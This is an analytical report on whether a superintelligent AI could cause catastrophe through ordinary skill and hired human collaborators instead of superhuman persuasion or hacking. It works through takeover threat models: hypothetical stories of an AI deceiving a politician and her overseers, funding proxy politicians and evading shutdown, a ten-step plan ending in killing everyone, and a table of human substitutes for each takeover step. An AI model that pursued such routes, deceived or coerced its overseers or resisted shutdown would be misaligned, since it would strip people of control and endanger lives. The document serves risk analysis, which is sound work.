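# Would a superintelligent AI need superhuman persuasion, hacking or research to cause a catastrophe, or could it work through willing people?

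## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Many writers on AI risk describe an ASI causing a catastrophe through an extraordinary skill, such as the ability to talk anyone into anything, break into any computer, or invent a weapon nobody can defend against. Others think ordinary skill would be enough, because the ASI could hire, attract or ally itself with people who would do the rest. Writers who disagree about this may still agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

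Two stories show the difference. In both, an AI that began as a company's product ends up with its own data centres, a power supply and a government that defends them, and no human institution can switch it off.

In the persuasion story, nobody wants a catastrophe at the start. The AI advises a senior politician, and its advice is nearly always right. One month it falsely tells her that her oldest adviser is working against her. The AI also wrote the think-tank report that makes him look foolish and many of the angry letters from voters. When she asks for the case in his favour, it gives her the weakest version, and she dismisses him. The AI does much the same to the engineer who guards its servers and to the general who distrusts it, until each has done something they would have refused to do a year earlier. The episode with the adviser comes from an online essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs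 may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*.

In the recruitment story, the AI is no more persuasive than a competent manager. It earns money online and advertises for people to rent offices, sign contracts and run servers. Some of them know their employer is an AI and don't mind. It finds others who already believe that machines should be in charge. It gives money and advice to a dozen ambitious politicians and drops the ones who get nowhere. Eventually one of them takes power and hands over land, electricity and soldiers because the arrangement suits him. Nobody has changed their mind about anything important. The part about the politicians is adapted from *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another online essay, which describes an AI backing many human proxies. Its author expects a superintelligent AI to find quicker ways to power, but argues that this one must be possible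 because human dictators have managed the equivalent.

Published accounts often mix persuasion with recruitment. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give an example of dangerous persuasion in which an AI wins over a dictator by offering him technological or political advantages. Because this is a bargain, it would serve equally well as an example of recruitment, and an AI could make the offer without unusual persuasive skill.

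### Superintelligence and the grades of catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes the definition in full. The definition doesn't specify which humans the machine must outperform. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is an ASI that, in a year or less, reliably does better on a problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who work on it for ten years with the technology of 2010. The 2010 limit prevents the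 humans from winning by building an ASI first. Such a system might consist of millions of copies running at once.

Genewein and colleagues add that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physical law and the limits of computation would still constrain it. Calling a system superintelligent therefore doesn't establish that it could persuade a particular general, or that a weapon it tried to build would be possible.

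"Catastrophe" varies even more from one writer to the next. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), some people who speak of AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Lawmakers use a far lower threshold. California's law on advanced AI (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage to property. People can't settle whether AI "needs" some skill to cause a catastrophe if one side means 50 casualties and the other means eight billion, so this report distinguishes three grades of catastrophe and names the one it means each time.

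Mass casualties is the lowest grade of catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggested tens of thousands of deaths as one mark of an "extreme" risk, which is a reasonable floor. A pandemic that killed five million people would belong in this grade, and only in this grade if governments survived it.

This report uses "takeover" to mean a permanent loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for policymakers, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical, and "takeover" here covers only the impossible cases. People might survive a takeover, in conditions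 ranging from dystopia to mere irrelevance. The AI also doesn't have to end up ruling. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control through disruption alone. For example, an AI that wrecked power grids and communications beyond repair could leave nobody in charge, including itself. "Takeover" is an awkward word for that case, but it is included here because the loss is just as permanent.

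Human extinction is the most severe grade of catastrophe, and some authors treat it as a form of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reserves "strict" loss of control for events of maximal severity and permanence, such as extinction. It calls loss of control "bounded" if it does great damage and people could contain it only with difficulty, and it uses mere "deviation" for events that do some harm but are relatively easy to contain.

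This question is about catastrophes that an AI actively causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes these from passive cases, in which people gradually hand so many decisions to machines that they can no longer take them back. Passive cases are also serious, but they involve no attacker, so the question of which skills an attacker needs doesn't apply to them.

### Threat models, routes and the question of motive

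A threat model describes who could do harm, by what steps, and with what abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies threat modeling to people who misuse AI. Analysts ask what the system can do, what kinds of people might exploit it and what they would do with it, and try to describe the most likely pathways to harm realistically. In the two stories above, the attacker is the AI itself, and the people around it are either obstacles or collaborators. A collaborator is anyone whose actions advance the AI's plan, whether or not they know it.

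A route is a way for an AI to get from its starting position to a catastrophe. Each route is named after the skill or the people it depends on. One threat model can contain several routes, and a sensible attacker would try more than one.

The question here is what an AI could do if it tried, which is separate from whether it would want to. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's case, treats means and goals as separate premises. One premise is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring every resource on earth, including humans, under its control. Others concern goals, such as the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final aim. Only the premise about means is at issue here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment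 that gives the system the access and opportunity. Setting propensity aside therefore leaves any estimate of the overall risk incomplete. People's willingness to help is still part of the question, because what the AI could do depends partly on whether anyone would accept its money or side with it.

### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

The picture of catastrophe through extraordinary skill owes a great deal to one chapter of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world:

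- intelligence amplification, or self-improvement, with which it makes itself smarter;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and getting out from under human control;
- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and also for escape;
- technology research, for weapons, surveillance and space travel;
- economic productivity, for money to spend on the takeover.

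An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world's civilisation combined. An AI that could hack better than every criminal gang and most intelligence agencies would still lack the hacking superpower.

Bostrom's takeover scenario explains why one system might have all six superpowers. Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. At some point it does most of that work alone, its intelligence rises sharply, and it acquires whichever superpowers it lacked. It then makes a long-term plan, behaves nicely while it prepares, and finally acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove the opposition. Because the system has every skill before it starts planning, there is little reason to ask which ones the takeover needs.

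The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the summary quotes, argues that greater intelligence need not bring greater power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, but Davis suggests it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. The elephant has a much bigger brain but does not rule over mice. If Davis is right, a very intelligent system might have none of the superpowers, since Bostrom defines them by comparison with all of civilisation. The objection is weaker against the recruitment story, in which the AI uses power that people already have.

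Bostrom's list isn't purely about skill, either, since money is only useful to an AI if somebody accepts it. AISafety.info, an introductory website with a similar list, includes superhuman persuasion but adds that the most straightforward way to persuade people may be to pay them. A commenter in the reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence 8* goes further, writing that an AI with superhuman social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, but that plenty of funds and human-level social skill could probably achieve the same. Money and ordinary social skill would then be a substitute for superhuman manipulation, meaning another way to get the same step done.

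### Superhuman compared with whom

People use "superhuman" in three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

"Superhuman" can mean, from weakest to strongest, better than the average person, better than the best person, or better than any human organisation. A chess program on a middling setting meets only the first standard, since it beats most people who know the rules but loses to a good club player. The same program at full strength meets the second, since it beats the world champion. A web search engine meets the third, since it finds a phrase among billions of pages in under a second, which no library could do by hiring more staff.

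The "Levels of AGI" scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), covers the first two senses. It ranks AI systems from the 50th percentile of skilled adults ("competent") through the 90th and 99th to "superhuman", which means outperforming every human. But it compares systems with individuals, and organisations can do things no individual can, such as build an airliner. A system could reach the top of the scale for hacking and still be weaker than a national intelligence service with thousands of staff, legal powers and people inside the phone companies. Genewein and colleagues measure ASI against organisations, and Bostrom's superpowers require even more.

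An AI attempting a takeover would face organisations, so it would need to be superhuman in the strongest sense to beat them directly. If a model out-argues ordinary members of the public in a test, that is evidence only that it is superhuman in the weakest sense.

### What it means to need a skill

An ASI is by definition superhuman at persuasion, programming and research, so asking whether it needs those skills is useful only as a counterfactual question. The question is then whether the catastrophe would still happen if the ASI lacked one of them and everything else stayed the same.

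A superintelligent AI might be unable to use superhuman persuasion, hacking or research for several reasons. It may lack the skill, since real systems tend to have uneven abilities; Genewein and colleagues expect progress to stay "jagged". Something may block the skill, as when the AI has no channel to the officials it would have to persuade, or the software it would have to enter has no flaw to exploit. Or it may have the skill only at the level of a competent human professional. The last case is the most informative, because few people doubt that an advanced AI could at least write a decent email or find a known bug.

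Bostrom's account raises a difficulty for this test, because an AI can use some skills to acquire others. An AI with strong research ability and poor social sense might study people until its social sense was excellent. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, sets out his general version of the point. A mind that is merely very fast, a large collective of lesser minds, and a mind of higher quality are each directly good at different things, but any of them could eventually build the others, so indirectly they can all do the same tasks. The test therefore has to exclude the skill for the whole attempt. An ASI that starts out unable to persuade anyone but learns to during the attempt doesn't count as lacking persuasion.

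The test also depends on distinguishing "necessary" from "sufficient". Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it isn't sufficient, because the car also needs a working battery. A taxi is sufficient to get a traveller to the station, but it isn't necessary if buses are running. A skill is necessary for a step in an AI's plan only if nothing else can take its place in that step.

Claims that a skill is necessary need different evidence from claims that it is sufficient. One workable plan without superhuman persuasion is enough to show that a takeover doesn't require it, and the recruitment story is a candidate. Showing that persuasion is sufficient requires an argument that it would overcome every obstacle, including the people who never talk to the AI. If persuasion and hacking would each be enough on their own, the catastrophe would still happen after removing either one. Neither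 would then count as necessary, although removing both might have prevented the catastrophe, so the test has to remove skills in combination as well as one at a time.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims have gone wrong. This test of sufficiency suits a company deciding whether to worry about a model. Shevlane and colleagues also note that the user, other AI systems or hired humans such as online crowdworkers can sometimes supply a missing capability. With that help, capabilities that look inadequate in the laboratory may be sufficient. For someone choosing which capabilities to block, necessity is a better guide, because blocking a skill achieves little if it is easy to replace.

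The answer also determines how early the danger begins. If a takeover requires persuasion or research beyond that of any human organisation, only an ASI, or a system with an ASI's strength in that one field, could carry it out. If professional-level skill and some willing people are enough, a system well short of ASI could do it. Experts have not settled this. Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions of loss of control and found that some writers tie it to superintelligence, others require an AI more intelligent than humans, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion among the relevant capabilities, along with planning, deception and self-replication, but sets no level for any of them and reports that experts disagree about the combination required.

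Some writers think AI could cause a catastrophe before it becomes superintelligent. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that human-level systems could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that tries to influence society because it cannot yet seize infrastructure, or judges that trying isn't worth the risk. Its author admits to being very uncertain, and the idea depends on AI staying at that intermediate level for a long time. If systems went from human-level to superintelligent within months, there would be little time for the slower routes, and scenarios that depend on superhuman skills would regain much of their importance.

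The answer also depends on the grade of catastrophe. A few people with a dangerous pathogen could cause mass casualties even if they were caught afterwards, but a takeover has to be defended against everyone who wants to undo it.

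## What a takeover would have to accomplish, and which steps have substitutes

To end human control permanently, an AI would have to do five things. It would have to get resources, meaning money, computing power, electricity and somewhere to put its machines. It would need physical work done, such as laying cables and unloading lorries. It would have to avoid shutdown, especially early on, when a few engineers could still turn it off. It would have to overcome opposition from armies, police, courts, voters and any rival AI. Finally, it would have to keep infrastructure running afterwards, since chips wear out and power stations break down. Only an AI willing to wreck civilisation beyond repair, including itself, could skip this last step.

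The table gives, for each function, the skills that could supply it and the human help that could replace them.

| Function | Skill that could supply it | Human help that could replace the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Getting resources | Hacking, to steal money and computing power | Customers, investors and donors; people who open accounts and rent servers |
| Doing physical work | Hacking into robots and automated factories; research that produces better machines | Hired workers and contractors |
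| Avoiding shutdown | Hacking, to copy itself out of reach; persuading or deceiving its overseers | Insiders who leave it running; people who host copies; a government that guards its data centres |
| Overcoming opposition | Research into weapons; hacking military systems; mass persuasion | Politicians, officers and police who already command force |
| Keeping infrastructure running | Research and engineering good enough to automate mines, power stations and chip factories | The existing workforce, under the AI's direction |

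Every row has an entry in the last column, which is the simplest argument that an AI could work through willing people. But an entry shows only that people could do the job in principle, not that an AI could recruit and keep enough of them. Relying on people also creates problems that relying on a skill doesn't, because people talk to their families, resign, demand more money and go to the police. A system administrator may notice stolen computing power without knowing who took it, but renting it through a hired agent creates a contract and a witness.

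The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists eleven mechanisms through which a misaligned AI might gain power, most of which fit the five functions. Money and computing power are resources. Automated infrastructure and human labour are ways to get physical work done. Secrecy mainly helps an AI avoid shutdown, while social influence and destructive capacity help it overcome opposition. The other four (hacking, improving its own capabilities, developing technology, and coordination among copies) could serve almost any function. The list has no separate entry for keeping infrastructure running after the takeover, although that function is important.

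Under human labour, he lists four ways an AI could get people to work for it: payment, including to people willing to break the law; promises of things like wealth, power or health; persuasion; and coercion, such as blackmail. An AI that was poor at persuasion could still use the other three. He adds that an AI's main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as selling people goods and services they value. Its customers would then bring in money and have a reason to object if anyone tried to switch it off.

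Carlsmith wrote the list partly to show how much could go wrong for the AI. He assumes systems that beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power but may be weak at others. Such a system may face well-equipped organisations with trustworthy AI of their own. Its hacking has to succeed against the defences of its time, which may be much better than today's. Scientific research can require laboratories and experiments that take time and that people would notice. He concludes that getting from seeking power to holding it is "non-trivial".

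*What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls predicting the details of a takeover "a relatively doomed venture", because an ASI would search far more options than humans can and would tend to favour strategies nobody had foreseen, since those are harder to defend against. This is a good reason not to treat the table as a forecast. An unforeseen technology might perform three of the functions at once. But MIRI also accepts that people can show some classes of scenario to be possible and set a rough lower bound on what an ASI could do. The last column of the table is useful for this, because if ordinary skill and human help would be enough, better options would only make the AI's task easier.

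### Who would run the power stations

Substitution looks weakest in the last row, and how weak depends on how severe the catastrophe is. People could still run the power stations after a takeover, but not after human extinction.

Today's AI depends completely on people. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI in this position would destroy itself if it killed everyone. Humans run the power plants and make the spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever, which relies on knowledge that nobody has written down.

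In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed marking the end of this dependence at the point when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thought this plausible within five to ten years. In a joint interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said AIs would more likely than not reach this point within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee's median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

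Much of the gap concerns robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their control software is poor, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is useless to most businesses. Lee also points to a sidewalk delivery robot he covered six years earlier, which worked well and needed no great technical breakthrough. The company has grown since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

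They also disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to replace specialists' knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep which machines from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge before a takeover, since automating the work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

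Cotra also describes a weaker milestone, in which an AI population relies on a small number of people doing unskilled work, who wear head cameras and take the AI's directions through earpieces. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he disputes how few people it would take. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if robots did most of the work. Lee first says tens of millions, then says he isn't sure of the figure but is confident that thousands would be too few. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. He also hopes people would refuse to live under that kind of direction.

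If Cotra is right about how many people an AI would need, it could hire or threaten them. If Lee is right, it would need something like the workforce of a large country, and no recruiter could vet and win over so many people individually. But it might not have to recruit them. Most people in an occupied country go on driving trains and repairing power lines, because they need their wages and their families need electricity. An AI that had already taken over could rely on those same needs, at least until people organised a strike. Before a takeover, the existing economy already does this work, and nobody has to know who benefits.

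Robots are the alternative to people for physical labour, and they could become a danger even if their makers intend no harm. A policy paper from RAND, an American research institute, warns of a future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Hacking would then give the AI that labour directly. The paper argues that good security practice could limit the risk.

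People debating this online have proposed a much smaller starting point, in which everyone dies at once and leaves behind one AI as capable as a first-rate human scientist. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels from houses and data centres and build more robots out of spare parts. One critic objected that the power grid would fail within days, then conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. In this scenario, the AI could do without the world's supply chains if it had enough time. But the scenario still assumes that robots can repair each other, which Lee doubts.

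### RAND's study of extinction

RAND has also examined whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, proposed the study and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

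The RAND researchers looked at three technologies. They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The strongest challenge to their hypothesis was the third technology, the deliberate release of gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", while admitting that an AI's role was unclear.

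Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that without all four the attempt would fail:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans, since finishing the job would take further action after society had collapsed.

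I think one word in the third requirement is too little evidence that catastrophe depends on superhuman persuasion.

 

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines persuasion broadly, as the ability to convince others to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs, so a job advertisement that gets a reply would count. The Sociable's summary of the RAND report describes the requirement as the ability to "persuade or deceive", which is broader still. For the pandemic scenario, the same summary lists generally capable robots as an alternative to human assistance.

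Very few people would knowingly work towards human extinction, and persuading ordinary people to do so would take extraordinary skill. But a willing collaborator, in the sense used here, only has to know that the employer is an AI. Someone who leases a warehouse or maintains a pump doesn't have to know what it is for. Ordinary hiring could therefore cover much of the first half of the requirement, as long as each task looks innocent on its own.

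Hiding the plan is harder, and hiring people adds to the difficulty because each extra worker might notice something. Large-scale industrial production is also difficult to conceal from inspectors, however loyal the staff. An AI relying on hired help for an extinction plot would need to be unusually good at dividing up work and disguising its purpose, which is closer to running a spy network than to winning arguments.

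Critics of the study replied that an AI could instead take control first and cause extinction later, if it wanted to. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one person in 8,000. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked, would have less need to hide, and could order people to build whatever it lacked.

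The reply is right that extinction needn't be the first step, and this considerably weakens two of the four requirements. Secrecy matters much less to an AI that nobody can remove, and control over physical systems comes with the takeover. The AI would still need to be able to carry on without humans before causing extinction, but it would have years to develop that ability. But Rotterdam is a weaker example than it looks. German troops were already fighting inside the country when the bombs fell, and the Dutch surrendered because they faced more bombing by an air force they could not stop. An AI would need some equivalent of those forces, so it would still have to overcome opposition.

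The reply also only moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every transition on the way to extinction, from the first harmful effects to the failure of any recovery, needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. By that standard, RAND's study tests a direct attack on the species and provides little evidence about how hard it would be to take control.

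### A ten-step plan with money and hired people

In 2023 a blogger who thought a hostile ASI would easily win tried to find out where other people disagreed. He ran a sequence of polls on Twitter about an ASI that was loose on the internet, much faster and smarter than humans, able to copy itself, and intent on killing everyone. To make the contest less one-sided, he ruled out self-improvement and fundamentally new technology. The ASI had to follow a simple plan:

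1. Get resources, including a lot of money.
2. Get people to do what it wants, for money or for other reasons.
3. Put those people to work on whatever it needs done.
4. Make sure that no rival ASI exists.
5. Keep gaining power.
6. Repeat these steps as needed.
7. Survive being noticed, because people don't shut down the internet or ban computers.
8. Have its people take control.
9. Automate infrastructure.
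10. Kill everyone.

Respondents rated how likely each step was to succeed, assuming the earlier steps had worked. For the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the ASI was favoured to succeed and 49.1% thought it wasn't. They were most doubtful about the step of stopping rival ASIs, which 43.7% expected to work and 48.6% did not. They were more confident that the ASI could get people to work for it than that it could make money.

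The respondents were Twitter users who came across one blogger's thread and chose to answer, so the 34.1% is no guide to public opinion. It is also not the probability that the plan would work, only the share of respondents who chose a particular answer. The comparison between steps is more useful because it shows where these respondents saw the difficulty, and hiring was not their main objection.

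The comparison needs care because some respondents probably weren't weighing each step separately. The blogger inferred that roughly the same 30% of people had doubted each of the last five steps. About a third doubted that the ASI could kill everyone even after it controlled the world and had automated everything it needed. They may not accept that a superintelligence would be so capable, or they may be imagining a different world from the one in the question. The wording "Have your people take control" also makes that step sound like a single action, when it includes most of what an army, a police force and a constitution exist to prevent.

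### A toy model of substitutes

Substitutes can make a takeover much more likely. Suppose the AI can perform each of the five functions either through its own skill or through human help, and that each way works with an invented probability of 0.5. A function fails only if both ways fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it succeeds with a probability of 0.75. The takeover needs all five functions, so its probability is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, compared with 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if there were only one way to perform each function. This arithmetic can easily mislead, because it assumes that each way succeeds or fails independently of the others.

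If the AI loses its skill in one function, that function depends on human help alone. Its probability falls to 0.5, and the takeover's probability falls to 0.5 × 0.75⁴, or about 0.16. If the AI keeps all its skills but nobody will help it, the probability of every function falls to 0.5, and the takeover's probability falls to 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

The model treats human help and skill identically, so an AI with no skill in any function would be left with 0.03, the same as an AI with no human help. Losing human help does more damage than losing a single skill because it affects more functions. People appear in all five rows of the table, while persuasion appears in two and hacking in four. If hacking were the only skill available in those four, losing it would leave about 0.05, nearly as bad for the AI as losing everyone's help.

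The calculation also wrongly assumes independence, meaning that success or failure at one function doesn't change the odds of the others. An AI good enough at engineering to automate a mine is probably good at hacking too. Money from the first function pays for workers in the second. If a newspaper exposes the plan, the AI may lose its contractors, political allies and server space at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying general factors such as capability and access, and note that failures can become correlated when important institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. Carlsmith makes each premise in his own argument conditional on the earlier ones, so each estimate already accounts for the previous steps.

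Two extreme cases show how much difference correlation can make. In one, a coin toss decides whether the AI's skill works in all five functions, and a separate toss decides whether human help does. In the other, one toss decides both.

| Assumption | Nothing removed | Skill removed from one function | Human help removed from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
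| One toss for skill, another for human help | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One toss for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one toss for skill and another for human help, the takeover succeeds if either comes up heads, so its probability of success starts at 0.75. Removing the AI's skill in one function now lowers that probability as much as removing all human help, because an AI that nobody will help needs skill in every function, and a single gap stops it. With one toss for everything, neither loss makes any difference, because skill and human help succeed or fail together and either can cover for the other.

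The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, and it may be different for skill than for human help. A contractor who wants the money and a general who wants to be president have little in common, so one may refuse while the other accepts. But a law against working for unsupervised AIs, or a public scandal, could affect both. Before relying on the 0.03, a defender would need to know whether one measure could cut off help in all five functions, or whether each kind of helper would need its own.

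In the model, the AI also gets only one try at each function. In practice, an AI that fails to hire one contractor can advertise for another, so its chance of eventually filling an ordinary job may be close to one, but a failed coup is much harder to repeat. Carlsmith adds that a strategically sophisticated system is less likely to attempt something that would probably fail. An AI that judged its chances at 0.24 might wait, keep earning money and making itself useful, and try when its odds improved.

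## Superhuman persuasion: what it means and how close AI is to it

Persuasion could help an AI avoid shutdown and overcome opposition, two of the five functions of a takeover. "Superhuman persuasion" means changing what people believe or do better than the best human persuaders can, but writers use the phrase for two very different levels of ability. In the weak sense, an AI changes people's minds more than a skilled human would in the same conversation. In the strong sense, it can persuade almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. An AI that shifts the average listener's views slightly more than a champion debater does is superhuman in the weak sense, but it might still never persuade a security guard to hand over the keys.

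The persuasion route to a takeover has three premises:

1. The AI can reach people who hold power.
2. It can move them to act against their own interests.
3. What those people then do is enough to end human control.

Hardly anyone has tested the third premise. Nearly all the experiments test whether AI can influence people, and most criticism of those experiments is about whether it can reach them.

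### Manipulation, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is separate because it works by taking away the person's options.

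Suppose an AI is trying to get an engineer to leave it running. It could show her accurate figures on what a shutdown would cost the hospitals that use it, which is rational persuasion. It could play on her guilt about an earlier outage, which is manipulation, or invent a patient who would die, which is deception. Threatening to publish her medical records would be coercion.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that some authors use "persuasion" to mean only rational persuasion. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, also treats manipulation as something separate in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). The broad definition, which includes manipulation, suits this question better because an AI attempting a takeover would have no reason to restrict itself to honest arguments.

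Even the broad definition excludes coercion and payment when they take no skill, such as when a robot points a gun at someone (Linch, 2026, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought). By that definition, an AI that hires a lorry driver at the going rate is not using persuasion.

### The AI-box experiments and Altman's forecast

The idea that a clever enough machine could talk its way past any guard owes a lot to a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, first played in 2002. Some people had told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless in a sealed computer that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper, so he offered to play the AI. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and could win by refusing to let the AI out. The AI player could not offer real money or favours. Yudkowsky won the first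 two games, against people who had been sure they would refuse. He later played three more for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. The players kept the conversations secret.

In the games, a human persuaded a few people who had thought no argument could move them. That is a good reason not to rely on a single confident guard. But five games among people who enjoyed arguing about AI are weak evidence about trained staff, and nobody outside the games can check which arguments worked. A gatekeeper who opened the imaginary box also lost only the bet and some pride. The rules helped the AI player too, because the gatekeeper had to stay and listen, while a real guard could end the conversation. Nearly all the modern experiments have the same problem.

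In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli quotes the forecast in full in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Altman didn't say which sense of superhuman persuasion he meant, but in the weak sense his forecast had come true by the middle of 2026.

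### Expert humans against AI

The best evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other universities. The paper, published in June and later revised, reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team preregistered the experiments, filing their plans publicly before collecting data.

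In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the average shift each group of human persuaders produced compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

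| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four rounds against 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead; typically some 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
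| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best persuader in most of the groups won £1,000. The coaching tool showed the debaters the researchers' instructions to the AI, how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After using it, they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The highest estimate for any person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's.

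The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted the average shift very closely.

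The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from volume, with little sign that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did. Volume is still a real advantage, since nobody outside an experiment would make an AI type slowly. But it should matter less in speech, because a listener can take in only so many words a minute. A general taking advice over lunch would hear far fewer than 294 words at a time. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI may not have the same lead over people the listener already knows and trusts.

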